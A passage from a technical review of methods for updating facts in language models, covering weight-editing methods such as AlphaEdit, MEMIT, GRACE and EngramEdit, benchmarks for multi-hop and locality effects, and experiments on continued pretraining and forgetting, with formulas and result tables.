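AlphaEdit calculates the projection P once and never updates it, so the formula protects the keys of earlier edits only with a penalty. That penalty grows with each edit and makes new facts harder to write. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) update P after every edit by removing the directions that the new keys use, which gives earlier corrections the same protection as the original knowledge. They report better retention for up to 10,000 edits. In the two-dimensional example, protecting (0.8, 0.6) and then (1, 0) would leave no free direction, so no further edit would be possible. A real layer also has finite room, though it would take much longer to fill.

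Another change concerns the target value. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit first choose v₁ and then calculate the weights, without checking how much of the planned change will survive. Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, show that under a simplified model of the update the surviving fraction is

β = ρ / (1 + ρ)

For a single MEMIT edit with no earlier ones, ρ = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁. In the example, ρ is 1, which gives the half-written edit above. The corresponding value for AlphaEdit is 0.36, which gives the 26%. Among 500 real requests from the question set ZsRE, the 95th percentile of ρ was 48.9 times the 5th, so the same settings can write one fact almost completely and another only weakly. MetaKE simulates the weight change while choosing v₁ and adjusts v₁ accordingly. Liu and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, so its benefit for the large models of late 2026 is unknown.

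Many newer models also lack the single matrix W that these formulas assume. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each word fragment to a few of many feed-forward blocks, so editing requires choosing which blocks to change and by how much. MoEEdit, a method from 2026, calculates a separate projection for each block and is designed to keep the routing stable.

### Why weak directions distort most

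The formulas so far describe what an edit does to other keys. Ren and colleagues ask what it does to the geometry of a layer's output. They collect the outputs h for n inputs, subtract the average, and find the principal directions, which are perpendicular axes along which the outputs vary. Each direction k has a singular value σₖ, and the typical size of the output along it is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts the output by an amount cₖ along that direction, the shift relative to the normal size is

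Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

Their theorem states that equal shifts therefore cause the greatest relative distortion where σₖ is smallest. This follows directly from the definition, so the argument depends mostly on three assumptions:

- Dimensional collapse: the singular values are very unequal, with a long tail of tiny ones.
- Small perturbation: a single edit changes the outputs little enough for a linear approximation to hold.
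- Local stability: the principal directions stay roughly the same over a short series of edits.

Ren and colleagues tested the first assumption by running 100,000 text samples through several models. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose layers have 4,096 output dimensions. The effective rank estimates how many of those dimensions the model uses.

| Layer | Effective rank | Largest singular value | Smallest singular value | Ratio |
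|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,249 | 194.1 | 3.38 × 10⁻⁶ | 57 million |
| 15 | 3,177 | 504.9 | 1.20 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 million |
| 30 | 2,066 | 4,922.3 | 3.85 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 million |
| 31 | 1,023 | 13,003.3 | 3.05 × 10⁻³ | 4.3 million |

In layer 30, the typical output is about 15.6 along the strongest direction and 0.00000012 along the weakest. A shift of 0.01 would be less than a thousandth of the normal size in the strongest direction and about 82,000 times the normal size in the weakest. The exact figures for the weakest directions may be imprecise, because ratios this large approach the limits of 32-bit arithmetic. Layers 5 and 15 use more than three quarters of their dimensions, so "collapse" may be too strong a word for them.

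The other assumptions are less well supported. A single ROME edit moved the output of layer 30 by 9.0 on average, more than half the typical size of its strongest direction, so it is hard to call these edits small. The weak directions also drifted quickly as edits accumulated. If the directions did stay fixed and every edit pushed the same way, the distortion would grow in proportion to the number of edits. Edits that pushed in different directions would partly cancel each other out.

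The theorem doesn't show that weak directions matter for meaning. A direction that the model hardly uses might carry a rare but important distinction, or nothing, in which case even a huge relative distortion would be harmless. It also doesn't show that edits concentrate their effect in weak directions, or that a large Rₖ leads to wrong answers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis.

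The paper offers some evidence that Rₖ is linked to the model's behavior. Over a series of ROME edits, the typical Rₖ had rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91 with the model's scores for reliability, generalization, locality and portability. But distortion and errors both tend to grow with the number of edits, so these correlations don't show whether one causes the other. For AlphaEdit, none of the four correlations was statistically significant. The theorem is a plausible explanation for the damage from repeated edits, and perhaps for why weight editing did worse than retrieval in the same paper, but this is far from settled.

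AlphaEdit's projection, P, doesn't remove this risk. It determines which keys trigger a change, while the target values determine the direction the output moves. An edit could leave the output for every protected key unchanged and still push the edited key's output along a weak direction.

### Keeping edits outside the main weights

Some editors leave W unchanged. GRACE keeps a codebook of keys and replacement values. When a question produces an internal state close enough to a stored key, the software substitutes the corresponding value. An operator can withdraw a correction by deleting its entry. WISE puts its edits in a separate copy of a feed-forward matrix, and a routing rule determines whether a question uses the copy or the original.

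These designs avoid cumulative damage to the original matrix, but the software has to recognize which questions each edit applies to. Ren and colleagues made a series of edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. With GRACE, the model answered 38% of the edited questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at 15.5%. On rephrasings it scored 3%, the same as before editing, which suggests that GRACE matched questions too narrowly. WISE did worse. With it, the model answered only 2% of the edited questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 7.5%.

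A newer kind of model comes with a separate memory built in. Alongside its usual layers, it has a large table with an entry for each short sequence of word fragments, and it looks up the sequences that end at the current position. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, correct facts by changing only what this table returns. Their method works in four steps:

1. The model writes four rephrasings of the question, because "the head of PayPal" and "who runs PayPal" can trigger different entries.
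2. The editor finds one change to the memory's output that makes the model give the new answer for all the phrasings.
3. It lists the entries that each phrasing triggers at the end of the subject's name, using sequences of two, three and four fragments.
4. It solves for all the entries together, with a larger penalty for changing short or common sequences, since unrelated text is more likely to trigger them.

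The last step uses the same kind of least-squares calculation as MEMIT. If A records which phrasing triggers which entry, B contains the desired changes and Λ the penalties, the changes to the entries are

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

Cai and colleagues tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in the memory table. The table below gives CounterFact scores after 2,000 edits.

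| | New answer preferred | Same, on rephrasings | Old answer preferred for nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

EngramEdit has a large advantage on nearby subjects, and after 5,000 edits the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. The remaining failures follow from how the lookup works. About 2% of rephrasings triggered none of the changed entries for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on rephrasings. On unrelated questions, over 92% of the new errors involved a changed entry.

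The method may also let a correction reach dependent facts without any link between their keys, if the model writes out its reasoning. The edited model correctly answered 36.9% of two-hop, 20.1% of three-hop and 15.1% of four-hop questions when it reasoned step by step, but only 9.5%, 2.8% and 5.5% when it answered directly. Cai and colleagues suggest that the written steps trigger the changed entries. Asked which computer maker PayPal's chief executive used to run, a model might first write "The chief executive of PayPal is", and that phrase would trigger the edited entry for Lores. A question that starts from Lores's name would probably still need its own edit.

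The table also makes corrections easier to withdraw. When Cai and colleagues switched off the changes tied to a fact, the model on average went back to preferring the old answer, and switching off other changes at random made no difference. But facts can share entries, so withdrawing one correction might weaken another. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have similar memories, but they use the surrounding text to decide how much each entry counts, so the formula above would only be approximate for them. Cai and colleagues worked out how to adapt it but ran all their experiments on LongCat-Flash-Lite.

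## Experiments on whether edited facts reach related answers

The formulas for weight editing predict that a model can state a new fact but still use the old one to answer dependent questions. Experiments have mostly confirmed this. They have also shown that many published success rates, even for the edited question itself, depended on lenient tests.

### The first tests of dependent questions

The two best-known tests, both from 2023, are RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, and MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues. MQuAKE uses multi-hop questions that chain two to four facts. A widely used version of it contains 3,000 invented edits, and another part, MQuAKE-T, contains real changes such as new chief executives and government officials.

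Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, give an example of a question that chains two facts:

1. Fernando Santos is a citizen of Portugal.
2. The head of state of Portugal is Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa.

The model has to complete a sentence that asks who currently heads the state of which Santos is a citizen. It must get from Santos to Portugal, which the sentence never mentions, and from Portugal to its president. Suppose an engineer now edits the model so that Santos is a citizen of Argentina. The right answer becomes Javier Milei, although the edit contains nothing about presidents. A model that still answers Rebelo de Sousa is using the old citizenship. If it names an earlier Argentine president, the edit has worked and the model's knowledge of Argentina is out of date. (Test items go stale too. Rebelo de Sousa's second term, the last he could serve in a row, ended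 in March 2026.)

In Zhao and colleagues' tests on MQuAKE, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 61.5% of direct questions after single ROME edits, but it correctly answered only 17.8% of two-hop, 9.8% of three-hop and 8.5% of four-hop questions. GPT-2 XL is a small model from 2019, so it may lack the other facts needed to answer many of the multi-hop questions.

Dong, Shen and colleagues tested that explanation on RippleEdits (*ChainEdit*, 2025). They edited Llama 3 8B with a variant of MEMIT and scored it on the original questions, on only the questions whose linking facts the model already knew, and with the linking facts written into the prompt.

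| Type of question | Original | Model knows the linking facts | Linking facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Facts that follow by a rule (logical generalization) | 19.3% | 19.5% | 33.1% |
| Chains of two facts (compositionality I and II) | 33.2% | 34.6% | 68.4% |
| Other names for the subject | 73.2% | 73.0% | 83.8% |

Almost none of the failures occurred because the model lacked the linking facts. It had those facts in its weights but didn't combine them with the edit. Putting them in the prompt doubled the score on chains, but some of that gain may come from copying. For example, a prompt that says Enrique Lores used to run HP already contains the answer to a question about which computer maker PayPal's chief executive used to run.

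### How testing inflated direct success

Testing a model on questions that depend on an edited fact only makes sense if the model has learned that fact. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) doubted that models usually do. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, picked the ones a model got wrong, and edited in the right answers one at a time. Six editing methods averaged a 38.5% success rate on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% in earlier papers.

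Much of the gap comes from a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer is "Enrique Lores". The testing software gives the model the question and checks whether its next word would be "Enrique". It then adds "Enrique" to the text, even if the model would have written something else, and checks the next word. A model that would have answered "Alex Chriss" can still get half the marks, because "Lores" is an easy guess after "Enrique". The test also stops once it reaches the length of the right answer, so anything the model would have written afterwards doesn't count.

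Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 of the questions under varying conditions. Each row of the table adds one change to the conditions in the row above.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, with the right answer's words supplied | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
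| Model writes its own answer | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model judges the answer as right or wrong | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

For every method except GRACE, the last change lowered scores the most. The edited models tended to keep writing after the right answer. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize and then repeated his name over and over. Others added something irrelevant or false. An operator could cut off some of these endings in software, so the last row probably slightly underrates methods whose output starts well. GRACE matches questions so narrowly that adding a line of instructions made most of its corrections disappear.

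Repeated editing was worse. After 1,000 sequential edits, the success rate averaged 9.3% across all methods and three models. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, WISE reached at most 19.5%, and ROME and MEMIT never got above 0.2%. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method reached 30% in the 1,000-edit batch experiments. The six methods did not include AlphaEdit, which gives earlier corrections some protection, and the study did not test dependent questions.

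### Does an edit change the fact or only the word?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspected that an edit often only ties a name to a new word. In one example, they changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, then asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The model often answered "English", which contradicts the edit. They tested nine methods of the ROME and MEMIT type, each with 2,000 edits. The table shows the share of completions that contained the new answer after MEMIT edited Llama 3 8B.

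| Question set | Plain question | Question with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

The result is less surprising because these editors take the key from the last fragment of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so the key for "Darrieux" is the same with or without a later "not". The edited layer therefore returns the same new value in both cases, and only later parts of the network can respond to the "not".

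Editing with negated statements had a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues edited the model with sentences of the form "is not English", it still answered "English" to 81.5% of plain CounterFact questions. They also tested Qwen2.5 7B after MEMIT edits. It gave the new answer to 93.4% of direct CounterFact questions, but when asked whether the new statements were true or false, it judged only 37.3% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

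The paper's conclusion that every method collapses on all four datasets is too strong, because on WikiCounterfact all nine methods gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated questions on Llama 3 8B. Language models tend to handle "not" poorly even without editing, so the edit may not be responsible for all of the effect. The true/false result is harder to explain away, because a model that had really replaced the old fact should be able to recognize the new one.

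### Tests of locality miss most of the damage

Locality, as defined earlier, compares the edited model with the original, but most benchmarks compare the edited model with a fixed list of right answers, or check whether it still prefers the old answer to the new one for a nearby subject. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who include several of the researchers behind the negation study, found that an unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the benchmark's answers on only 33% of 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE. A wrong answer after an edit may therefore reflect something the model never knew, rather than damage from the edit.

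They then varied the weight that MEMIT gives to protecting old facts, normally 15,000, from 150 to 1.5 million. The usual scores barely moved. On ZsRE they even rose after editing, from 38.5% to between 39.4% and 43.4%. To measure the change directly, Liu and colleagues compared the k most likely next fragments before and after the edit:

overlap = |S ∩ S′| / k

Here S is the original model's set of k fragments and S′ is the edited model's. With k = 1, the measure is the share of questions for which the most likely next fragment stays the same. That share was 82.6% with the strongest protection and 29.4% with the weakest. At the normal setting it was 43.6%, so the start of the answer changed for more than half of the questions the edit should not have affected.

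Some of those changes are harmless. A switch from "MIT" to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" counts as a change although the meaning is the same. The measure also covers only the first fragment of each answer. Even so, it separates methods that score similarly on the usual tests. AlphaEdit scored slightly better than MEMIT on the usual ZsRE measure (45.3% against 43.3%), but only 32.6% of its first fragments stayed the same, against 46.0% for MEMIT. Comparing the edited model with the original is more useful to an operator who wants to know whether a correction disturbed anything else, and it needs no answer key.

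### Editing the path between two facts

ROME and MEMIT change the layers where a model looks up a fact about the subject. A multi-hop question also needs the parts of the network that carry the intermediate result forward, and Zhao and colleagues tried to edit those as well. They ran the sentence about Santos and a matching one about Lionel Messi, then scored each connection e between two parts of the network:

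φ(e) ≈ (x₁ − x₂) × the average gradient of the loss with respect to x

Here x₁ and x₂ are the signals along the connection for Santos and for Messi, and the average runs over five steps between the two inputs. A connection scores high if its signal differs between the sentences and the output depends on that signal. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers kept the top 4,000 connections as the "circuit" for the question and trained small additions only to the weights inside it.

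Multi-hop accuracy rose to 50.4%, from 35.0% for the best earlier method, CaKE, which trains the model on made-up multi-hop examples. Direct accuracy was lower, at 64.9% against 71.7%. In a separate comparison on 1,000 cases, the choice of connections made a large difference:

| Parts of GPT-2 Large that the edit could change | Direct | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| The whole network | 61.4% | 39.3% |
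| Feed-forward layers only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Randomly chosen connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |

This supports the idea that changing the stored fact is not enough. But the advantage over CaKE shrank to three percentage points on the larger GPT-J, and the study covered only single edits. The method finds the circuit by running the same chain of facts that the question will test, so an engineer would need to know in advance which dependent questions matter.

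### Training a model to use the new fact

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, worked with larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and gave up the single calculated edit in favour of a short training run. For each new fact:

1. Another model writes a short background story, much like a news report, that explains the change and connects it to known facts.
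2. The model to be corrected writes questions that need the new fact as a middle step, such as the slogan of the company that a new chief executive runs.
3. A copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt.
4. The model learns to produce the same answers, mostly without seeing the story.

The researchers also built FictBio, a test set based on realistic changes from MQuAKE-T, such as new officials and chief executives. They replaced the real people with fictional ones so the models couldn't have learned about them in training. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B, where "reasoning" means the model writes out its steps before answering.

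| Method | Direct questions, with reasoning | Dependent questions, no reasoning | Dependent questions, with reasoning | Questions that need several new facts, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 17.5% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions | 96.5% | 86.5% | 83.5% | 37.5% |
| Learning from the copy, direct questions only | 98.2% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 84.4% |
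| Learning from the copy, multi-step questions | 98.2% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 99.0% |

Without reasoning, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 96.5% of direct questions, a result the table leaves out. When the model wrote out its steps, this fell to 17.5%. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so the 17.5% figure may be the most important number in the study for anyone thinking of editing one.

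The paper credits its multi-step questions for the improvement, and they clearly help when a question needs several new facts at once. For ordinary dependent questions, though, most of the gain over AlphaEdit came from training of any kind, since plain fine-tuning on direct questions already reached 86.5%. The training moderately harmed other knowledge, with accuracy on neighboring facts falling from 97.0% to 90.4%, or to 95.4% when the model reasoned. Gao and colleagues also saw the model apply new facts where they didn't belong.

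### When written reasoning returns to the old fact

The same training worked much less reliably on invented edits from MQuAKE. A model trained only on final answers got 89.0% of dependent questions right when it answered immediately, but 43.6% when it reasoned first. In one case it recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, but then labeled it "fictional" in its reasoning and went back to what it had known before. Training on the copy's full reasoning as well as its answers brought the score to 83.0%.

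The form of the new information also mattered. When the copy received a bare statement instead of a story, it sometimes reasoned as if the user wanted it to assume the fact. The trained model learned to do the same, treating the fact as a temporary premise. A press release or a regulatory filing would probably work better than a one-line statement, though Gao and colleagues tested only stories that another model had written.

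Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CRANE* that models that take both pictures and text can reject a supplied fact outright. In one test, the prompt paired a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, with the statement that the building was Brasenose College, Oxford. In its written reasoning, the model recognized the library and dismissed the statement. Over the whole test set, the reasoning model Vision-R1 accepted and used the supplied fact in 57.2% of cases when the picture was compatible with it, and in 10.8% when the picture contradicted it. For LLaVA-1.5, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning, the figures were 99.7% and 92.3%.

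Vision-R1 was relying on what it could see, not on an outdated memory, so these figures are weak evidence about stale facts. It was also right about the library. But Huang and colleagues treated the rejections as failures and trained a different model of the same size to put the supplied fact above the picture. That model used the fact in 96.9% of the contradictory cases. However, when the system was asked about pictures unrelated to any correction, an irrelevant fact affected about a third of its responses. A stricter filter on which facts reached the prompt reduced this to a quarter. An operator who copies this approach can expect the model to accept corrections more readily, but also to be misled more easily.

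Their weight-editing results are more directly relevant. Vision-R1 normally puts its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. After fine-tuning or WISE edits, none of its outputs kept this format, and after GRACE edits only 0.5% did. These models all have seven billion parameters, and larger ones may tolerate editing better.

### Editing the related facts as well

If a model doesn't infer the consequences of an edit, software can work them out and edit them in too, as ChainEdit does. Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for recurring patterns, such as "a person's mother is the spouse of the person's father", and asked a language model which of the 3,120 candidate rules usually hold. They kept about 180. When an edit gives Alice a new father, Carol, the system finds this rule, asks the model who Carol's spouse is, and gets the answer Mary. It then edits in both facts together,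 that Carol is Alice's father and that Mary is Alice's mother.

With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, the score for logical generalization rose from 18.6% to 58.7%. Success on the edited fact itself fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT works poorly when it makes several edits to the same subject at once. A variant that fixes this problem scored 61.5% on logical generalization and 98.2% on the edited fact. With MEMIT, the score on two-fact chains rose only slightly, from 34.3% to 37.4%.

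ChainEdit has two weaknesses that these scores don't capture. First, a rule that usually holds will sometimes produce a false fact, for example if Mary is Alice's stepmother. Second, ChainEdit takes the linking fact from the model's own memory, so if Carol has remarried since the training cutoff, it writes an outdated fact into the weights as though it were new. An operator could avoid the second problem by looking up the linking facts in a current source.

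Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, treat the facts that should change and those that should stay as one problem. In their tests of five existing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the related facts changed as they should, but 64.7% of the facts to preserve changed as well. Their method, JNO, chooses the new values v for a whole group of related facts together by minimizing

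Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

- The logarithm makes each new answer oᵢ likely.
- The sum with α keeps each value near the layer's old output, Wkᵢ. The number dᵢ grows with the similarity between the edited key and the closest key that should keep its output, so riskier edits have to be smaller.
- The sum with β draws together the values of facts with similar keys, because one matrix can't easily send two similar keys to very different places. The weight sᵢⱼ is larger the closer the keys are.

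Before changing any weights, the system checks whether the planned values would produce the new answers. If they wouldn't, it refuses the edit, as it did for 3.7% of requests. The table compares JNO with the best score among nine other methods on each measure, for 839 RippleEdits edits on Llama 3 8B.

| Measure | Best other method | JNO |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Logical generalization | 63.1% | 72.1% |
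| Chains of two facts | 49.3% | 58.2% |
| Other names for the subject | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| Unrelated facts about the same subject | 58.7% | 72.4% |
| Other valid answers that should remain | 49.7% | 63.8% |

Most of the loss on the edited fact here comes from counting the refusals as failures. For an accountable operator, a refusal is better than a silent failure because it shows which fact needs to be corrected another way.

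Huang and colleagues gave the other methods the same related facts to edit, so those methods scored much higher than in earlier studies. Plain MEMIT reached 58.3% on logical generalization, almost exactly the score Dong and colleagues got by adding ChainEdit to MEMIT. The two set-ups differ, but most of the gain seems to come from listing the related facts, and a smaller part from the mathematics of writing them into the model. In a check of 200 requests per dataset, 92.5% of the groups of related facts for RippleEdits and 87.0% of those for ZsRE were free of errors and conflicts.

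### From invented edits to real changes

Most of these experiments used invented facts, which make it clear whether an answer came from the edit. If a model gives English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the answer must have come from the edit, whereas a model that names Lores as PayPal's chief executive might have learned that in training. Invented edits are therefore well suited to measuring whether a method can change a chosen answer and what else changes with it.

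Tests that use absurd edits are a poor guide to how a reasoning model will treat a real correction. One edit in Gao and colleagues' tests made Swedish the official language of Japan, which a model ought to doubt. When it reasoned before answering, Qwen3-32B got 94.4% of the questions that depended on edited facts right for the realistic changes in FictBio, but only 43.6% for the invented ones in MQuAKE, after the same answer-only training. Plausibility may not explain the whole gap, because MQuAKE questions can involve up to four edited facts. The gap still suggests that such tests exaggerate how often a model would reject a true update.

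FictBio could err in the other direction because its fictional executives have no past, whereas Lores appears in years of text as the head of HP. A model that has learned about his move to PayPal still has those associations, which could resurface when someone asks which company he runs. Testing with real changes from after the training cutoff, as Hase and colleagues suggest, would avoid this problem, provided the tester first confirms that the unedited model doesn't know the answers.

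The largest models in these studies have 32 and 70 billion parameters, and most have eight billion or fewer. Larger models may combine facts better, but only the developers of the leading closed models can edit their weights to test this.

These benchmarks are also in English, the language of the edits, so high scores on them don't establish that a correction reaches a user who asks in Vietnamese or Arabic. Whether it does may depend on how the name is written. "PayPal" looks the same in a Spanish question and probably produces a similar key. If the name of a person or country is written in a different script, the model splits it into different tokens, and the edit might not take effect. An operator who serves several languages should test the corrected model on both direct and dependent questions in each one.

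## Experiments on training models further with newer text

Unlike weight editing, which needs a list of corrections, continued pretraining needs only newer text. In experiments on small models, it added some new knowledge and did little damage on average, but each update also turned many right answers into wrong ones.

### How continued pretraining works

The objective is the same as in the original training. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write the loss on a text of T word fragments w₁, …, w_T as

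L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each fragment that actually comes next. To update a model, a developer:

1. collects text from after the cutoff and filters out poor pages;
2. loads the existing weights and gradually raises the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves them;
3. calculates the loss on a batch of text, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this for the rest of the text while reducing the learning rate;
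4. repeats the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions.

If a batch contains the words "PayPal's chief executive, Enrique Lores", the training step makes "Enrique" more likely after "PayPal's chief executive". Nothing in the loss indicates that Lores replaced Alex Chriss, whose name becomes less likely only because the probabilities must add up to one.

### Defences against forgetting

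Each training step on new text also changes weights that the model uses for other facts. The most direct defence is to replay old text during training, but the choice of text matters. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, a 2026 study of facts that change over time, the model lost about 25% of the past-year answers it used to get right about facts missing from the replay. Its accuracy on a separate test set of facts did not fall. A model with this kind of loss could forget who ran PayPal in 2025. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a separate review schedule for each old example, because uniform sampling replays examples the model still remembers and misses ones it is likely to forget.

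Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W + cBA

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and c sets the size of the change. A ROME edit adds one column multiplied by one row and calculates both directly, whereas LoRA learns r such pairs by training. An operator who keeps the addition separate can undo the whole update by removing it.

Sparse memory finetuning adds a large table of keys and values to the model and updates only the rows that the current batch uses most. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that the method learned more of the target facts than LoRA or full finetuning and caused much less forgetting. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues reproduced only part of this result on a model with half a billion parameters.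 Forgetting was again lower, but the model gained 2.5 percentage points on a medical exam, less than with the other two methods.

In distillation, the model being updated learns to match the output probabilities of another model, often an earlier version of itself. The earlier version can first read a document about the change, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that, on three models, this kind of distillation balanced learning and forgetting better than ordinary fine-tuning did.

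### Six models and sixteen months of web pages

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tested an approach close to what a developer would do. They trained six open models, with one to eight billion parameters each, on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. For most models the crawls ran from March 2024 to June 2025, and the main collection had six billion word fragments. They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of true/false and multiple-choice questions that software generates from each day's news.

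The main score is macro-F1. For each possible answer, such as "yes", let P be the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and R the share of questions with the right answer "yes" that the model gets. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average over the possible answers. A model that always answers "yes" to a balanced set of questions has an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 of only 0.33.

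| Model | Change in macro-F1, before cutoff | Change in macro-F1, after cutoff | True/false answers gained, after cutoff | True/false answers lost, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | +0.06 | +0.09 | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | +0.04 | +0.07 | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.02 | +0.04 | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | +0.02 | 16.0% | 14.2% |
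| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.01 | −0.01 | 10.7% | 11.8% |

On average, macro-F1 rose by 0.043 on questions about events after the cutoff and by 0.027 on questions about earlier events. Average accuracy on 13 tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model. The OLMo2 models, which were among those that gained most on the news questions, had the largest losses, about 0.06 on a test of commonsense questions.

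A larger collection of 40 billion fragments, with looser quality filtering, added little. LoRA did nearly as well as full training and saved memory, but not time. With a rank of 256, it raised the after-cutoff score of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.484 to 0.534, compared with 0.540 for full training. The gains survived in the two models that Öncel and colleagues then trained to follow instructions. Further training on human preferences increased the gains in OLMo2-7B but slightly reduced them in Llama-3.1-8B.

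The gain of 0.043 probably overstates how many new facts the models learned. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the last crawl, about events the models could not have read about. The average score on these questions still rose by 0.028, about two thirds of the original gain. Better background knowledge may explain some of this rise, and so may greater skill at this type of question. Gemma's after-cutoff score on true/false questions rose by 0.11 in macro-F1 but only 0.04 in accuracy, which suggests that it had become less likely to give the same answer every time.

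The models also did not improve much more on questions written from articles in their training text than on questions from other articles. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorized pages. But an operator who wants a model to learn a particular change would hope for a larger gain on the articles it has read. A single pass through a large web collection may not be enough to teach a fact that appears in only a few articles.

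The gains also varied widely between models. With Llama-3.1-8B excluded, they were smaller in models that had more original training per parameter. If this pattern is real, heavily trained commercial models could be harder to update, but six models are too few to establish it, and none is close in size to the leading systems of late 2026.

### Gained and lost answers

OLMo2-7B's score improved the most, but the model still went from right to wrong on 13.1% of the after-cutoff true/false questions. It went from wrong to right on 25.3%, a net gain of 12.2 percentage points. The paper's separate accuracy figures show a rise of only about nine points for this model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

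A model can lose a correct answer without forgetting a fact, because the original answer may have been a guess. A model that guessed at random on true/false questions before and after training would switch from wrong to right on 25% of them and from right to wrong on another 25%. The original OLMo2-7B got only 54% of these questions right, so many of the answers it lost were probably lucky guesses, as were some of those it gained. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing succeeds less often, it gained 11.8% and lost 6.0%.

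Models that gained more also tended to lose more. Across 191 comparisons covering different models, learning rates and training methods, the best-fitting line was

share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 2.5 percentage points

By this formula, an update that corrects 20% of answers turns 14.5% from right to wrong. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses. An average score doesn't show these losses, so an operator should ask the same questions before and after an update and list every answer that went from right to wrong. Asking each question in several phrasings would help separate forgotten facts from lucky guesses.

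Some of the lost knowledge may still be in the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on a model that learned new facts in twenty successive rounds. When the model could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. Of 327 wrong answers about such facts, 225 contained something from a later fact. Such a model, if asked who heads PayPal, might name the new head of another company, which would count as a confabulation even though the update caused it.

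*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found that finetuning on new facts reduced a model's recall of old ones, and that removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored it. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Outdated facts might survive in the same way. A model that no longer names Chriss may still have the association, and later training could conceivably make it easier to recall again.

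### Old pages in new crawls

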